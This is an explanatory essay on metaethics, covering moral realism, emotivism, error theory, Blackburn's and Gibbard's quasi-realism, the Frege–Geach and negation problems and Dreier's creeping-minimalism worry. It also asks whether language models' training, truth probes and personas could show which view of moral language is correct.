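# Quasi-realism, creeping minimalism and whether language models can tell moral realism from expressivism

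## Realism, expressivism and what a text-trained network learns

Metaethics is the study of what people are doing when they call an act right or wrong, and whether anything makes such judgements true. It leaves aside which acts are wrong. Two people can agree that stealing is wrong, and refrain from it for the same reasons, but disagree about what kind of judgement they share. Moral realists take it to be a belief about a moral fact. Expressivists explain its meaning by the practical attitude it expresses, such as disapproval of stealing or a plan not to steal. Some expressivists are also quasi-realists, a term from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. They try to show that someone who starts from attitudes alone can earn the right to speak of moral truth, facts and mistakes just as realists do.

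Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge amounts of human writing, a good deal of it moral talk. So one can ask whether anything in such a network bears on which of these views is right.

### Four accounts of "Stealing is wrong"

At face value, "Stealing is wrong" does the same job as "The cat is brown": it picks something out and ascribes a property to it. Realists accept that reading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), they agree that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of the claims are true. Many realists add that some of these facts obtain whatever anyone thinks or feels, and "moral realism" here means the view with that addition. In Dancy's comparison (*Moral realism*, 2011), people can no more make an act right by agreeing that it is right than make a bomb safe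 by agreeing that it is safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* uses the example of a diamond, which is carbon no matter what anyone believes but is worth $1,000 only because people value it at that. Realists think the wrongness of stealing is like the diamond's being carbon.

A. J. Ayer, a British philosopher and logical positivist, rejected the face-value reading. *Old-School Expressivism* (2022), a Harvard lecture handout, says the positivists' central principle was that a literally meaningful statement must be either open to empirical test or true by virtue of meaning. "Stealing is wrong" appears to be neither, and Ayer concluded in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) that it has no factual content. On his account, "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" adds to "You stole that money" only what a tone of horror would add, and "Stealing money is wrong" amounts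 to "Stealing money!!", with the exclamation marks showing disapproval. He thought moral words also serve to stir up similar feelings in other people and so get them to act. This view is called emotivism, and it is an early form of expressivism.

Emotivism is easily confused with subjectivism, the view that moral sentences report the speaker's attitudes. For a subjectivist, "Stealing is wrong" means "I disapprove of stealing", which is true if the speaker disapproves and false if not. Ayer denied that the two sentences mean the same. For an emotivist, someone who says "Stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval without reporting it, much as a bored guest can show boredom by tone and gesture while talking about something else. Ayer accepted the odd consequence that two people who differ over stealing do not, strictly, contradict each other. They can argue about what the thief did, about motives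 and about effects, but if they agree on all of that and still differ, they have nothing left to argue about.

Emotivism also has trouble explaining moral sentences that are embedded in longer ones. A person can say "If stealing is wrong, then paying someone to steal is wrong" without disapproving of anything, so the words "stealing is wrong" cannot be expressing disapproval there. Yet they must mean the same thing there as they do on their own, or the conditional and "Stealing is wrong" would not together imply that paying someone to steal is wrong. This is called the Frege–Geach problem, after the philosophers Gottlob Frege and Peter Geach.

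Modern expressivists no longer compare moral sentences to outbursts, but they still explain what the sentences mean by the attitudes they express. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, they hold that every moral sentence, including complex ones, is paired with a state of mind that determines its meaning. Allan Gibbard, who developed the most systematic version, first said the basic state was accepting norms and later said it was something close to intending. Very roughly, a person who thinks stealing is wrong has plans that rule it out, including plans for situations they will never face. Plans can clash with one another, while it isn't obvious that cries of horror can, and this gives expressivists a starting point for a logic of moral sentences.

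Error theorists agree with realists that moral sentences ascribe moral properties, but deny that anything has those properties. For John Mackie, whose *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) is the standard source, someone who says "Stealing is wrong" ascribes to stealing a wrongness it doesn't have, though an error theorist can still detest theft. The usual comparison is with an atheist, who thinks that a believer who says "God loves you" is making a genuine claim, but that there is no God for it to be true of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism*, Mackie thought the world lacked "objective prescriptions", which are demands on conduct whose authority does not depend on what the person under them wants.

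### What moral words mean and what there is

Realists and error theorists are both cognitivists. They hold that moral sentences express beliefs and can be true or false. Non-cognitivists traditionally hold that a moral sentence expresses a state of mind closer to desire or approval than to belief, and that the sentence is not true or false in any substantial sense. Ayer is a clear case. Modern expressivists are harder to classify. The Harvard handout notes that they resist the label "non-cognitivist", since many of them think moral knowledge is possible. They can also call "Stealing is wrong" true if, as minimalists suppose, calling a sentence true does little more than repeat it.

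Mackie's combination of views depends on the distinction between a theory of what moral words mean and a theory of which moral facts exist. If philosophers established that "Stealing is wrong" ascribes a property to stealing, that would refute Ayer. But it would not show that stealing has the property, just as a correct definition of "witch" does not show that there are witches. As a review in The New York Review of Books explained, Mackie insisted that analysis of moral language can at best make explicit what its users believe about objective values, and the users may be confused or wrong. A realist therefore has to show both that moral sentences ascribe properties and that things have those properties. Expressivists make their case about language and thought, and if they are right, there is little point in looking for the facts that moral sentences were supposed to report.

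### How a network learns from text

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. After "Stealing is", it might give "wrong" a high probability, "illegal" a lower one and "brown" almost none. During training, an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually follows in a document more probable, and repeats this across a vast body of text. In statistical terms, training minimises the divergence between the model's distribution and that of the training text, nearly all of which people wrote (*Pretrained Persona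 Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, 2026).

The network learns from written usage which moral sentences people accept, which they reject, and what they infer from them. It doesn't need a list of moral facts or a record of anyone's feelings.

A simple training objective can produce a complicated network. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that continuing the worked solution to a multiplication problem requires a method of multiplying. They also give a story in which Linda asks David, an ex-colleague, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. Continuing it requires some model of what David wants. Presumably, predicting the next reply in a quarrel about theft well would also require some knowledge of what people treat as an excuse.

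The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises that vector layer by layer using the surrounding text. The values it computes along the way are its activations. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "bat", whose vector may start with features related to both animals and sport, then lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. Researchers can record every activation exactly, whereas a brain scan typically averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons at a time. It is much harder to work out what the activations represent.

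One tool for that is the probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property off a network's activations. To make a probe for truth, researchers run true and false statements through the model and record the activations at some layer. They usually use the last token because, as *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) explains, that position contains information from the whole input. Then they fit a linear boundary between the true and false statements. If the two groups separate along some direction in activation space, that direction is a truth direction. Keller and Eisenmann describe an experiment in which Bürger and colleagues used activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small language model, to predict the truth of unambiguous statements with 94% accuracy.

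That result shows that the activations carry information a classifier can use to sort true statements from false ones, but it doesn't show what the information is about. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Levinstein and Herrmann found earlier truth probes failed on changes as simple as negation, which suggested that the probes had learned features that merely correlated with truth in their training data. There is even more reason to suspect this with moral sentences. Most people accept the sentence "Stealing is wrong" and disapprove of stealing, and if realists are right, the sentence also states a fact. A probe that fires on it could be responding to the acceptance, the disapproval or the fact.

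The training text has many authors, so a network that predicts it well has to vary its output with who seems to be speaking. For example, a document that opens as a sermon is likely to go on to condemn theft, but one that opens as an unrepentant burglar's memoir may not. A persona is a viewpoint or character that a model adopts in response to its context or instructions. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) says that researchers use the word vaguely, and ties it to the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents.

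In post-training, developers train the network further on curated conversations and reinforce the answers that human raters prefer, until it reliably replies as one helpful character, usually called the Assistant. Its voice becomes more consistent, and it is less free than before to speak as anyone. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* hypothesizes that the Assistant inherits its values from fragments of many speakers' personas, so developers do not choose them from scratch at this stage.

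Post-training also ties a model only loosely to its default character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, prompted three models to play 275 roles, recorded their activations, and found that the main axis of variation tracked how close a model was to its default Assistant. Coding and how-to questions kept the models near that default, while emotionally charged conversations and pressing them to reflect on their own processes moved them away from it. This makes it harder to learn about a model's moral states by asking, since the questions are liable to change which character answers.

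### Three questions that people run together

There are three separate questions here: what people mean when they say that stealing is wrong, whether there is a moral fact about stealing, and whether a language model that produces the sentence has any moral state of its own, such as a belief that stealing is wrong or something like disapproval. Realists and expressivists disagree about what people mean, while realists and error theorists agree about that but disagree about whether there are moral facts, and neither dispute is about machines.

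Philosophers have begun a separate debate about whether the models' outputs mean anything. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that they don't, because models lack the right kinds of intentions. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, recommends asking instead whether models meet the conditions set by the best theories of linguistic content. Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, thinks such disputes mix up different dimensions of meaning, and borrows Huw Price's distinction between representing something through a role in inference and representing it by tracking the environment.

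Even if the most dismissive of these positions is correct and a model means nothing by its words, the network could still be evidence about what people mean, just as a recording of an argument is evidence about what the speakers mean. But if researchers found something very like a plan against stealing inside a model, it would not follow that human moral words express plans, because the developers might have trained the assistant to refuse to help thieves. A network that learns from text has contact with moral facts only through what people wrote, so if Mackie was right that people's moral judgments are in error, the network will have learned that error.

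Even the question about the model's own states could be about either the Assistant or the network that generates that character. Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to talk about the Assistant's beliefs and values, as readers do with a character in a story, but riskier to ascribe any to the network. If the Assistant talks like a convinced realist, that may mostly reflect how its developers and training text shaped the character.

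The puzzle concerns what people's moral sentences mean. Ayer's emotivism was comparatively easy to test against usage, because people do call moral claims true, reason with them and contradict one another about them, and Ayer had to explain much of this away. Quasi-realists try to keep all of it. If they succeed, they can accept "It is true that stealing is wrong" and even "Stealing would be wrong if everybody approved of it", exactly as realists do. Some philosophers doubt that much then separates the two sides. Streumer (2025) argues in *Quasi-Realism for Realists* that the remaining difference between expressivism and reductive realism is unimportant. Reductive realism identifies moral properties with properties that can also be described in non-moral terms. If both theories allow the same sentences, two worlds could have identical libraries even though realists are right about what moral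 sentences mean in one and expressivists are right in the other. A network that learns to predict text would have the same sentences to learn from in both worlds, so it is unclear what in its answers or activations could reveal which one it came from.

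## How quasi-realism reproduces realist moral talk

Blackburn set out quasi-realism in *Spreading the Word* (1984) and developed it in *Essays in Quasi-Realism* (1993) and *Ruling Passions* (1998). Gibbard developed a similar theory based on plans in *Thinking How to Live* (2003). How closely the two libraries could match depends on how much of realist talk these theories can reproduce.

Suppose Ruth, a realist, is arguing with Quentin, a quasi-realist. She suspects that he doesn't take morality seriously, so she makes five claims about cruelty, each meant to be harder for him to accept than the one before:

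1. Cruelty is wrong.
2. It is true that cruelty is wrong, and I believe it.
3. Cruelty has the property of being wrong, and "Cruelty is wrong" represents that fact.
4. Cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it.
5. We know that cruelty is wrong, and anyone who denies it is mistaken.

Quentin accepts all five. But he has to explain what he is doing when he says such things, and he can't do that by citing moral facts that his judgements respond to.

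### From disapproval to moral facts

Quentin can say "Cruelty is wrong" because he uses it to express disapproval of cruelty. Köhler (2021) writes in *How to Have Your Quasi-Cake and Quasi-Eat It Too* that, for expressivists, moral judgements have a directive role, meaning that they regulate a person's beliefs, intentions and emotions. So Quentin's disapproval will tend to make him avoid cruelty, feel guilty if he doesn't, and think less of people who enjoy it.

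It is less obvious why people would need declarative sentences to express attitudes. Blackburn (2023), in *An Ethical Dialogue*, suggests that the grammar lets people explore whether their attitudes and beliefs are defensible taken together. A football fan can express the same attitude by sneering at Tottenham or by saying "Tottenham sucks". He can't put a sneer into an if-clause, but he can say "If Tottenham sucks, then Everton is even worse" without anyone concluding that sucking is a mysterious property of football teams.

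Gibbard gives plans a similar role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that people need to think about what to do in situations they aren't in, including other people's, and that a language for such thinking would work much like our talk of what people ought to do. His theory also explains why it makes no sense to call one act wrong and another right if they are alike in every other way. Planners have to pick out situations by features they can recognise, so they can't plan differently for two situations that share all those features. Gibbard thought planners could not avoid property talk. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) quotes him as saying that people deciding what to do must think as if some properties included a conclusive "to-be-doneness".

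To accept that it is true that cruelty is wrong, and that cruelty has the property of being wrong, Quentin adds minimalism. It consists of four schemas:

- Truth: "P" is true if and only if P.
- Belief: "P" expresses a belief if and only if "P" is apt to be true or false.
- Property: x has the property of being F if and only if "x is F" is true.
- Representation: "P" represents x as F if and only if "P" has the truth condition that x is F.

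Ruth could accept most of this. Quentin is a minimalist because he also claims that there is nothing more to these notions than the schemas, so a theory of meaning cannot appeal to anything deeper about truth or representation.

He can now work through Ruth's claims. He already accepts that cruelty is wrong, so by the truth schema he accepts that "Cruelty is wrong" is true. The sentence is declarative and people assert it, deny it and argue from it, so he counts it as capable of being true or false. By the belief schema, it expresses a belief. His state of mind is still disapproval, but "belief" now means whatever state people express by asserting such a sentence. Since the sentence is true, cruelty has the property of being wrong. The sentence also represents cruelty as wrong, because it is true just when cruelty is wrong. "It is a fact that cruelty is wrong" adds nothing to "Cruelty is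 wrong".

In a passage Köhler quotes from *Essays in Quasi-Realism*, Blackburn says that once someone accepts that moral sentences can be true, calling injustice a feature of social arrangements adds no theoretical risk, because features are only abstractions from predicates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this route the fast track, which is Blackburn's own name for it. Quasi-realists who take it first justify calling moral sentences true, and can then use much of the other realist talk without further argument. On the slow track, they explain what people use each realist-sounding construction to do, one at a time.

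In a 2012 lecture, *One Cheer for Realism; One for Rationalism* (Blackburn 2014), however, Blackburn says that, unlike Derek Parfit, he would never talk of special "normative properties". He thinks there are natural properties, such as causing pain, which people can speak of in a normative tone. The two remarks are compatible if "property" in the earlier one is just a grammatical convenience. But then Ruth can't tell from Quentin's words alone whether he has given her what she wanted.

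### Mind-independence as a moral claim

"Cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it" seems to be where Quentin should stop talking like a realist. If moral judgements express disapproval, it may seem that nothing could be wrong in a world without disapproval.

Quentin doesn't think that anyone's disapproval makes cruelty wrong, though. When Ruth asks him to imagine a world in which everybody approves of tormenting cats, he considers what happens there and responds with the attitudes he actually has. The cats still suffer, and he objects to their suffering, so he condemns the tormenting and probably the approval as well. On this first-order reading, Ruth's claim is itself a moral judgement, roughly that cruelty is wrong because of what it does to its victims, whatever onlookers feel.

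Someone who says that enough approval can make it acceptable to torment a cat is taking a moral position, and a nasty one. Commenting on Ronald Dworkin for the Brown Electronic Article Review Service, Blackburn wrote that he had always insisted that "it takes a value to make a value". Köhler compares the effect to therapy: reading claims about mind-independence as first-order moral claims doesn't prove that there are mind-independent moral facts, but it can make doubts about them look misguided.

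Quasi-realists handle the word "really" in a similar way. The realist in Blackburn's dialogue says that after the concentration camps people needed the evil to be real, not just something we call evil. The quasi-realist agrees that it really was evil. He explains that people add "really" to emphasise that horror is the reaction to have and that they don't regard the matter as debatable.

Ruth may protest that she was making a claim about what sort of thing wrongness is, and that Quentin has turned it into another condemnation of cruelty. He can ask her to put the point in words that he can't read as a moral claim, which is hard because he has already explained "independent", "fact" and "real" in his own way. Even if the first-order reading is a fair account of ordinary speech, it may create a problem for quasi-realists. Sharon Street argues that if they accept mind-independent moral truths,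 they must explain, as realists must, how people's attitudes came to match those truths.

### Knowledge and mistakes

Quentin can easily say that other people are mistaken. Suppose Boris thinks cruelty is harmless fun, while Quentin accepts that it is wrong. Ayer had to say that two such people do not strictly contradict each other, but Quentin rejects what Boris says. Blackburn's example is giving a tenth of one's income to charity. If he has concluded that people ought to give that much, he thinks those who disagree are wrong. A relativist who says that each side has its own truth has only avoided saying whether people should give the money.

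However, disagreement doesn't imply error. Köhler thinks pumpkin is tasty and his son doesn't, but neither need be mistaken. It is also hard to see how Quentin could think himself mistaken, since his moral judgements express attitudes he really has.

Blackburn answers in *Ruling Passions* that people have attitudes about how to form attitudes. He admires information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. He sees that other people sometimes lack these qualities and form bad opinions as a result, and he thinks it would be smug to exempt himself. Suppose Quentin sees nothing wrong with boiling lobsters alive but adds that he might be mistaken. He is allowing that he might change his mind if he knew more about lobsters or imagined the boiling more vividly, and that the change would be an improvement. Andy Egan objects that this leaves a quasi-realist unable to suspect himself of a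 mistake that would survive every improvement.

Quasi-realism treats moral knowledge similarly. A person has moral knowledge when they form a true judgement in a trustworthy way, and which ways are trustworthy is partly a moral question. In his lecture, Blackburn mentions plenty of modest moral knowledge, such as that happiness is better than misery and cooperation better than war. He regards such questions as closed. If somebody wanted to reopen one, he would be puzzled and might wonder about that person's virtue.

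Boris could object that he too has improved, by getting over his squeamishness. Quentin will rely on his other moral views to reply that this was no improvement. Blackburn accepts that, borrowing Otto Neurath's image of sailors repairing a boat at sea, who have to stand on some planks while they inspect others. This is circular in a way, and Ruth might want a standard from outside morality. It isn't clear that she has one, since to test whether conscience is a reliable guide to moral facts, she would have to check its verdicts against moral claims she already accepts.

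### Moral arguments and the word "not"

Ruth's five claims are all free-standing assertions. People also reason with moral sentences, and there the Frege–Geach problem comes back in a sharper form. Take this argument, which has the form that logicians call modus ponens:

- Cruelty is wrong.
- If cruelty is wrong, then getting your little brother to be cruel is wrong.
- So getting your little brother to be cruel is wrong.

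This argument is clearly valid. But even Boris could accept the second premise without disapproving of cruelty, so if "cruelty is wrong" meant only disapproval, the words would mean different things in the two premises. The argument would then be invalid, like "Banks lend money, and rivers have banks, so rivers have something that lends money."

An example from James Dreier suggests that declarative grammar and a truth schema are not enough to solve this problem. Minimalism may seem to solve it because the truth schema gives "Cruelty is wrong" a truth condition, and logic textbooks explain "if", "and" and "not" by how the truth of the whole depends on the truth of the parts. In Dreier's example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies* retells it, people first use an invented word in "Hiyo, Bob!" to get Bob's attention, and later use "Bob is hiyo"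 for the same purpose. The new sentence is grammatical, and a theorist can lay down the usual rules of inference for longer sentences that contain it, but it is quite unclear what "If Bob is hiyo, then there is a dingo about" would mean. Philosophers still dispute how much more an expressivist needs to supply.

In 1984 Blackburn tried to explain moral conditionals in terms of attitudes towards attitudes. On his account, someone who says "If cruelty is wrong, then getting your little brother to be cruel is wrong" approves of letting disapproval of cruelty lead to disapproval of getting a little brother to be cruel. If that person disapproves of cruelty but has no objection to getting his brother to be cruel, his attitudes clash, and Blackburn says he has a "fractured sensibility".

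Critics replied that a fractured sensibility isn't a contradiction. The person lacks an attitude that he approves of having, but people often fall short of their own standards without contradicting themselves. Mark van Roojen argued this using sentences such as "Laughing is wrong, but I don't believe that it is." Someone who said this would be in an incoherent state of mind, but what they said could be true, since laughing might be wrong without their believing it. If every such clash of attitudes counted as a logical inconsistency, expressivists would find contradictions where ordinary speakers find none. Blackburn also proposed, more broadly, to base logic on commitments, which can be beliefs or attitudes. *Minimalism and quasi-realism* objects that he is revising logic everywhere just to deal with moral sentences in unasserted positions.

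There may well be a logic of attitudes. R. M. Hare had pointed out that "If it is raining, take an umbrella" combines with "It is raining" in much the same way as "If it is raining, you will take an umbrella" does. The critics therefore can't simply insist that logic holds only between beliefs, but expressivists have to explain how a logic of attitudes works.

Expressivists have surprising difficulty explaining the word "not". Nicholas Unwin pointed out that it can go in three places in "Boris believes that cruelty is wrong", but in only two in "Boris disapproves of cruelty". The last column of the table gives Mark Schroeder's proposed repair.

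| Belief | Disapproval | Schroeder's repair |
|---|---|---|
| Boris believes that cruelty is wrong | Boris disapproves of cruelty | Boris is for blaming people for cruelty |
| Boris does not believe that cruelty is wrong | Boris does not disapprove of cruelty | Boris is not for blaming people for cruelty |
| Boris believes that not being cruel is wrong | Boris disapproves of not being cruel | Boris is for blaming people for not being cruel |
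| Boris believes that cruelty is not wrong | | Boris is for not blaming people for cruelty |

The gap matters because the missing attitude is the one that contradicts "Cruelty is wrong". An expressivist could fill it with a new attitude and say that Boris tolerates cruelty, but would then have to explain why disapproving of something is inconsistent with tolerating it. Inconsistency between beliefs is easy to explain. Believing that the cat is brown is inconsistent with believing that it isn't, because the same attitude has contradictory contents. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons take inconsistencies between different attitudes as basic, and they need infinitely many of them. Their critics doubt that this explains anything.

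Schroeder recovers the easy explanation by using a single attitude, being for something, and adding "blaming" to what it is directed at, which makes room for another "not". But many sentences mix moral and factual parts, so he has to treat factual belief as a kind of being for as well. On this view, to believe that grass is green is to be for proceeding as if it is. To make negation work for those beliefs, he has to give each sentence two contents. He expected further trouble with tense, words like "might" and quantifiers like "every", and thought this counted against expressivism generally.

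### Gibbard's plans and worlds

Gibbard's system is neater. It uses pairs, each made up of a possible world, which settles every matter of fact, and a hyperplan, which settles what to do in every situation anyone could be in. The content of a judgement is the set of pairs it doesn't rule out. "Grass is green" rules out pairs because of their worlds, while "Cruelty is wrong" rules out every pair whose hyperplan allows cruelty.

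If [A] is the set of pairs that A leaves, the logical words work like this:

- "Not A" leaves the pairs outside [A].
- "A and B" leaves the pairs in both [A] and [B].
- "A or B" leaves the pairs in at least one of them.
- "If A, then B" leaves the pairs that are outside [A] or inside [B].

An argument is valid if every pair inside all its premises is also inside its conclusion. Modus ponens is valid because any pair that is inside [A], and is either outside [A] or inside [B], must be inside [B].

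Suppose there are only two possible worlds, one in which lobsters feel pain when boiled and one in which they don't, and only two plans, "Never cause pain" and "Do as you like". That makes four pairs of a world and a plan. The premise "If lobsters feel pain when boiled, boiling them is wrong" rules out only the pair that combines pain with "Do as you like". The premise "Lobsters feel pain when boiled" rules out both pairs without pain. The only pair left combines pain with "Never cause pain", and under that plan boiling lobsters is wrong. The argument is therefore valid, although one premise is purely factual and the other mixes fact and morals.

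The pairs also capture each placement of "not". We can represent Boris's state of mind by the pairs he hasn't ruled out. He believes that cruelty is wrong if the plan in every remaining pair forbids it. He does not believe it is wrong if at least one of these plans allows it, and he believes it is not wrong only if all of them allow it.

Schroeder doubts that this solves the negation problem. The sets give the right logical results whatever attitude ruling out a plan turns out to be, and Dreier points out that a realist could use the same pairs, with the second member standing for one possible view of which acts are really wrong. Gibbard therefore still has to explain why the attitudes themselves conflict. He can say that someone who rules out every plan that allows cruelty and every plan that forbids it has no plan left to act on, which sounds like inconsistency. But he also has to distinguish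 indifference from indecision. A man who doesn't mind which of two jackets he wears and a man who hasn't decided between them may both have no plan against either, but only the first thinks that both are permissible. The sets don't capture this difference. Dreier suggests that expressivists might capture it by starting from preferences, which seems promising.

Other expressivists give moral sentences some descriptive content and use it to explain why moral arguments are valid. In one version, if Quentin disapproves of whatever causes needless pain, then when he says "Cruelty is wrong" he both expresses that disapproval and says that cruelty causes needless pain. His valid arguments are then valid in the ordinary sense that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, provided that he doesn't change his attitudes partway through an argument.

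Expressivism could be tested against usage on this part of the dispute. If expressivists can't account for moral logic, their theory implies that the argument about the little brother equivocates, or that "Cruelty is wrong" and "Cruelty is not wrong" don't contradict each other. But people accept such arguments and treat such pairs as contradictory, and they do so in writing, where a language model would pick up the pattern. Usage would then count against expressivism, though error theorists would gain as much as realists, since they too give moral sentences ordinary contents. The present evidence against expressivism is much weaker. No expressivist has a logic that satisfies everyone, but Gibbard's is close enough to the ordinary one that we can't safely assume a difference in the inferences people make.

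### Making sense of moral claims and defending them

When Blackburn writes that an expressivist "can" call moral claims true, he might mean that the expressivist can make sense of doing so or is entitled to do so. Köhler thinks philosophers have conflated two projects here. The first, which he calls conciliatory expressivism, aims to show that ordinary moral talk is intelligible if expressivism is right. It includes addressing the Frege–Geach problem and explaining what people do when they say "It is true that cruelty is wrong". The second, for which he reserves the name "quasi-realism", aims to show that such claims are true. On the first-order reading, Quentin can do that only by moral argument, because to show that it is true that cruelty is wrong, he has to show that cruelty is wrong.

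Köhler uses the distinction to answer a challenge from Terence Cuneo. Cuneo (2020) holds that every metaethical theory must explain certain data, including that people can make moral mistakes and that some moral judgements are justified. He thinks both thin and thick expressivists have trouble doing this. Thin expressivists explain only how people can sensibly say that some moral judgements are justified, not the fact that some are. Thick expressivists agree that there are moral facts, but call them mere shadows of moral thought and talk. Cuneo asks how anyone comes to understand that torture is wrong. If the moral facts help to explain this, thick expressivists have given up their ban on using such facts in explanations. If they don't, it looks like a coincidence that anyone gets it right.

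Köhler replies that explaining what it is to judge torture wrong is a different task from explaining why the judgement is justified. Expressivists keep moral facts out of the first explanation, but the second belongs to moral inquiry, where Quentin may cite moral facts as freely as anyone. He can say, for instance, that torturing animals is wrong because inflicting pain is wrong. This clears quasi-realists of inconsistency, but it probably won't satisfy Cuneo. He counts "Some moral judgements are justified" among the neutral starting points of metaethics, whereas Köhler thinks a theory may end up placing it elsewhere.

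Köhler also admits that quasi-realists have done little of the moral work they have assigned themselves. One of the few arguments he can offer for the general claim that there are moral facts comes from Christine Tiefensee. She argues that a morality in which no moral question had an answer would leave people to their moral conflicts, so it would be morally worse than one in which some did, and that a moral theory cannot be true if another is morally better. Many readers will see this as wishful thinking, though Köhler cites defenders of that kind of reasoning. Usage bears only on the first project, because what people say can show whether expressivists have understood moral talk but can't show that cruelty is wrong.

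### Blackburn and Boyd

In "How to Be a Moral Realist" (1988), Richard Boyd defined moral realism by three theses:

1. Moral statements are true or false, at least approximately.
2. Their truth or falsity is largely independent of our moral opinions and theories.
3. Ordinary moral reasoning, together with ordinary scientific and factual reasoning, is in many circumstances a reliable way of gaining and improving moral knowledge.

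Blackburn accepts all three claims exactly as Boyd states them, according to *Solving the problem of creeping minimalism* (Simpson 2017), which quotes him from a 2015 paper: "I agree to all these claims". Quentin's constructions show how he can. Minimalism lets him say that moral statements are true, the first-order reading lets him say that their truth doesn't depend on opinion, and the account of improvement lets him say that there is moral knowledge.

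Blackburn expresses the same agreement in his lecture, but remarks that he arrives at it very differently from many other philosophers. Boyd thinks that moral words refer to natural properties, such as meeting a cluster of basic human needs, which regulate how people use the words. Blackburn agrees that morality serves such needs, but thinks that reference leaves something out. He imagines teenagers who despise fat people and say "fat" with a sneer. Adults who use the word without the sneer apply it to exactly the same people, so someone who knew only whom the word applies to would miss the contempt. Blackburn thinks moral words also express attitudes in addition to referring. Boyd's three theses don't rule that out, so a definition meant to distinguish moral realism from other views also fits its best-known expressivist critic. Dreier's problem is to say what, if anything, still separates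 realism from expressivism.

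## How minimalism threatens to erase the difference

In his 2004 paper "Meta-Ethics and the Problem of Creeping Minimalism", Dreier worried that quasi-realists may imitate realists so well that nobody can say what the two sides still disagree about. Moretti, in *On creeping minimalism and the nature of minimal entities*, quotes his summary: "Minimalism sucks the substance out of heavy-duty metaphysical concepts". Expressivists want that result for "true", because it lets them call moral claims true, as other people do. But minimalism also has the same effect on the other words that philosophers use to define realism.

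### From truth to representation

Suppose Ruth stops asking whether Quentin takes cruelty seriously and tries to say how their theories differ. She first says that realists think moral claims can be true. That distinguishes her view from Ayer's, but Quentin also thinks they can be true.

So she says that true moral claims correspond to facts. Moretti gives a minimalist schema for this too: "S" is true if and only if "S" corresponds to the facts. Quentin treats "That corresponds to the facts" as a long-winded way of agreeing. Appealing to properties doesn't help her either, because there is a minimalist schema for those too.

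Ruth can't distinguish her view from Quentin's just by saying that moral judgments are beliefs, because Quentin already calls his disapproval of cruelty a belief, in the minimal sense. Her appeal to belief looks more promising than her claims about what the world contains only because it is about minds.

The remaining notion is representation. Akhlaghi (2023), in *The Problems of Creeping Minimalism*, says that Blackburn suggested in 2006 that he could be a minimalist about all these notions except representation, but that his later work shows him willing to include it. If he includes it, Ruth has no marks left to distinguish realism from expressivism.

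Quentin can't easily stop partway because, as Moretti points out, nobody can use one minimal notion without using many of the others. For example, once we can say that someone judges *that cruelty is wrong*, they can also believe it, a sentence can represent it and it can be called true.

Expressivists did not invent minimalism to solve their own problems. Moretti takes the main argument for it from the philosopher Paul Horwich. Suppose someone trusts the Pope on every subject. They can't repeat all his claims, since they don't know what they all are, but they can say "Everything the Pope says is true." Horwich thinks "true" exists mainly for such purposes, and that truth has no hidden nature for philosophers to discover. If he is correct, expressivists are as entitled to the word as anyone else.

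Streumer imagines Ruth protesting that her claim about mind-independence does not express an attitude. Quentin could interpret even that protest as expressing an attitude, namely disapproval of interpreting her claim in that way. If he always replied like this, he would arrive at what Streumer calls "super-quasi-realism". Robust realists think that some moral properties are not descriptive. Anyone who tried to hold super-quasi-realism would accept and reject exactly what robust realists do, and so would end up believing robust realism instead. Streumer doesn't think this makes super-quasi-realism false. Dreier's quasi-realist aims only to vindicate ordinary moral thought and language, but it may be hard to say where ordinary thought ends.

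One could conclude that Quentin has become a realist without noticing. Moretti finds it implausible that realism could come so easily. Quentin wouldn't welcome the conclusion either, since expressivism was attractive because it explained moral judgement without needing moral facts. If he now believes in moral facts in every sense that Ruth does, it is unclear what he has gained from expressivism.

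### Thin and thick truth

The natural suggestion is to distinguish two kinds of truth. To be thinly true, a sentence only has to satisfy the schema. It is thickly true if it also stands in some relation to the world, such as correspondence, that could help explain what sentences mean. We can split fact, property, belief and representation in the same way. Expressivists then accept that moral sentences can be thinly true but, unlike realists, deny that they can be thickly true. Matti Eklund holds that a solution must look roughly like this, and Akhlaghi calls the strategy "bifurcation".

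Quentin can't accept it, because his minimalism is a view about the only notion of truth there is. Many minimalists say that the correspondence theory is not just false but unintelligible as an account of truth. When Ruth insists that she means *true*, Quentin thinks she is only emphasizing the same word. He can't even call moral truth "merely thin", because "merely" suggests that there is a thicker kind of truth.

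Not all minimalists need be so strict. Moretti thinks they can allow thicker notions in some fields, where there is more to say than the schemas. On that basis, Moretti argues that the debate about realism survives as one between realists and antirealists or, with some restrictions, between realists and error theorists. But Moretti also says that the debate between realists and non-cognitivists is no longer fruitful once minimalism has spread. Ruth and Quentin's dispute descends from that debate, so Moretti's argument does little to save it.

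### Two problems under one name

Akhlaghi argues that philosophers have been discussing two different problems:

1. If minimalism is true, how do realism and quasi-realism differ?
2. If quasi-realists adopt minimalism and realists do not, how do the two views differ?

Ruth can dismiss the first problem by rejecting minimalism. Anyone who takes up the problem can't solve it with thick notions, because its premise is that there aren't any. Camil Golub seems to have this version of the problem in mind when he asks for a conflict that would persist even if all talk of moral truths and facts were internal to morality.

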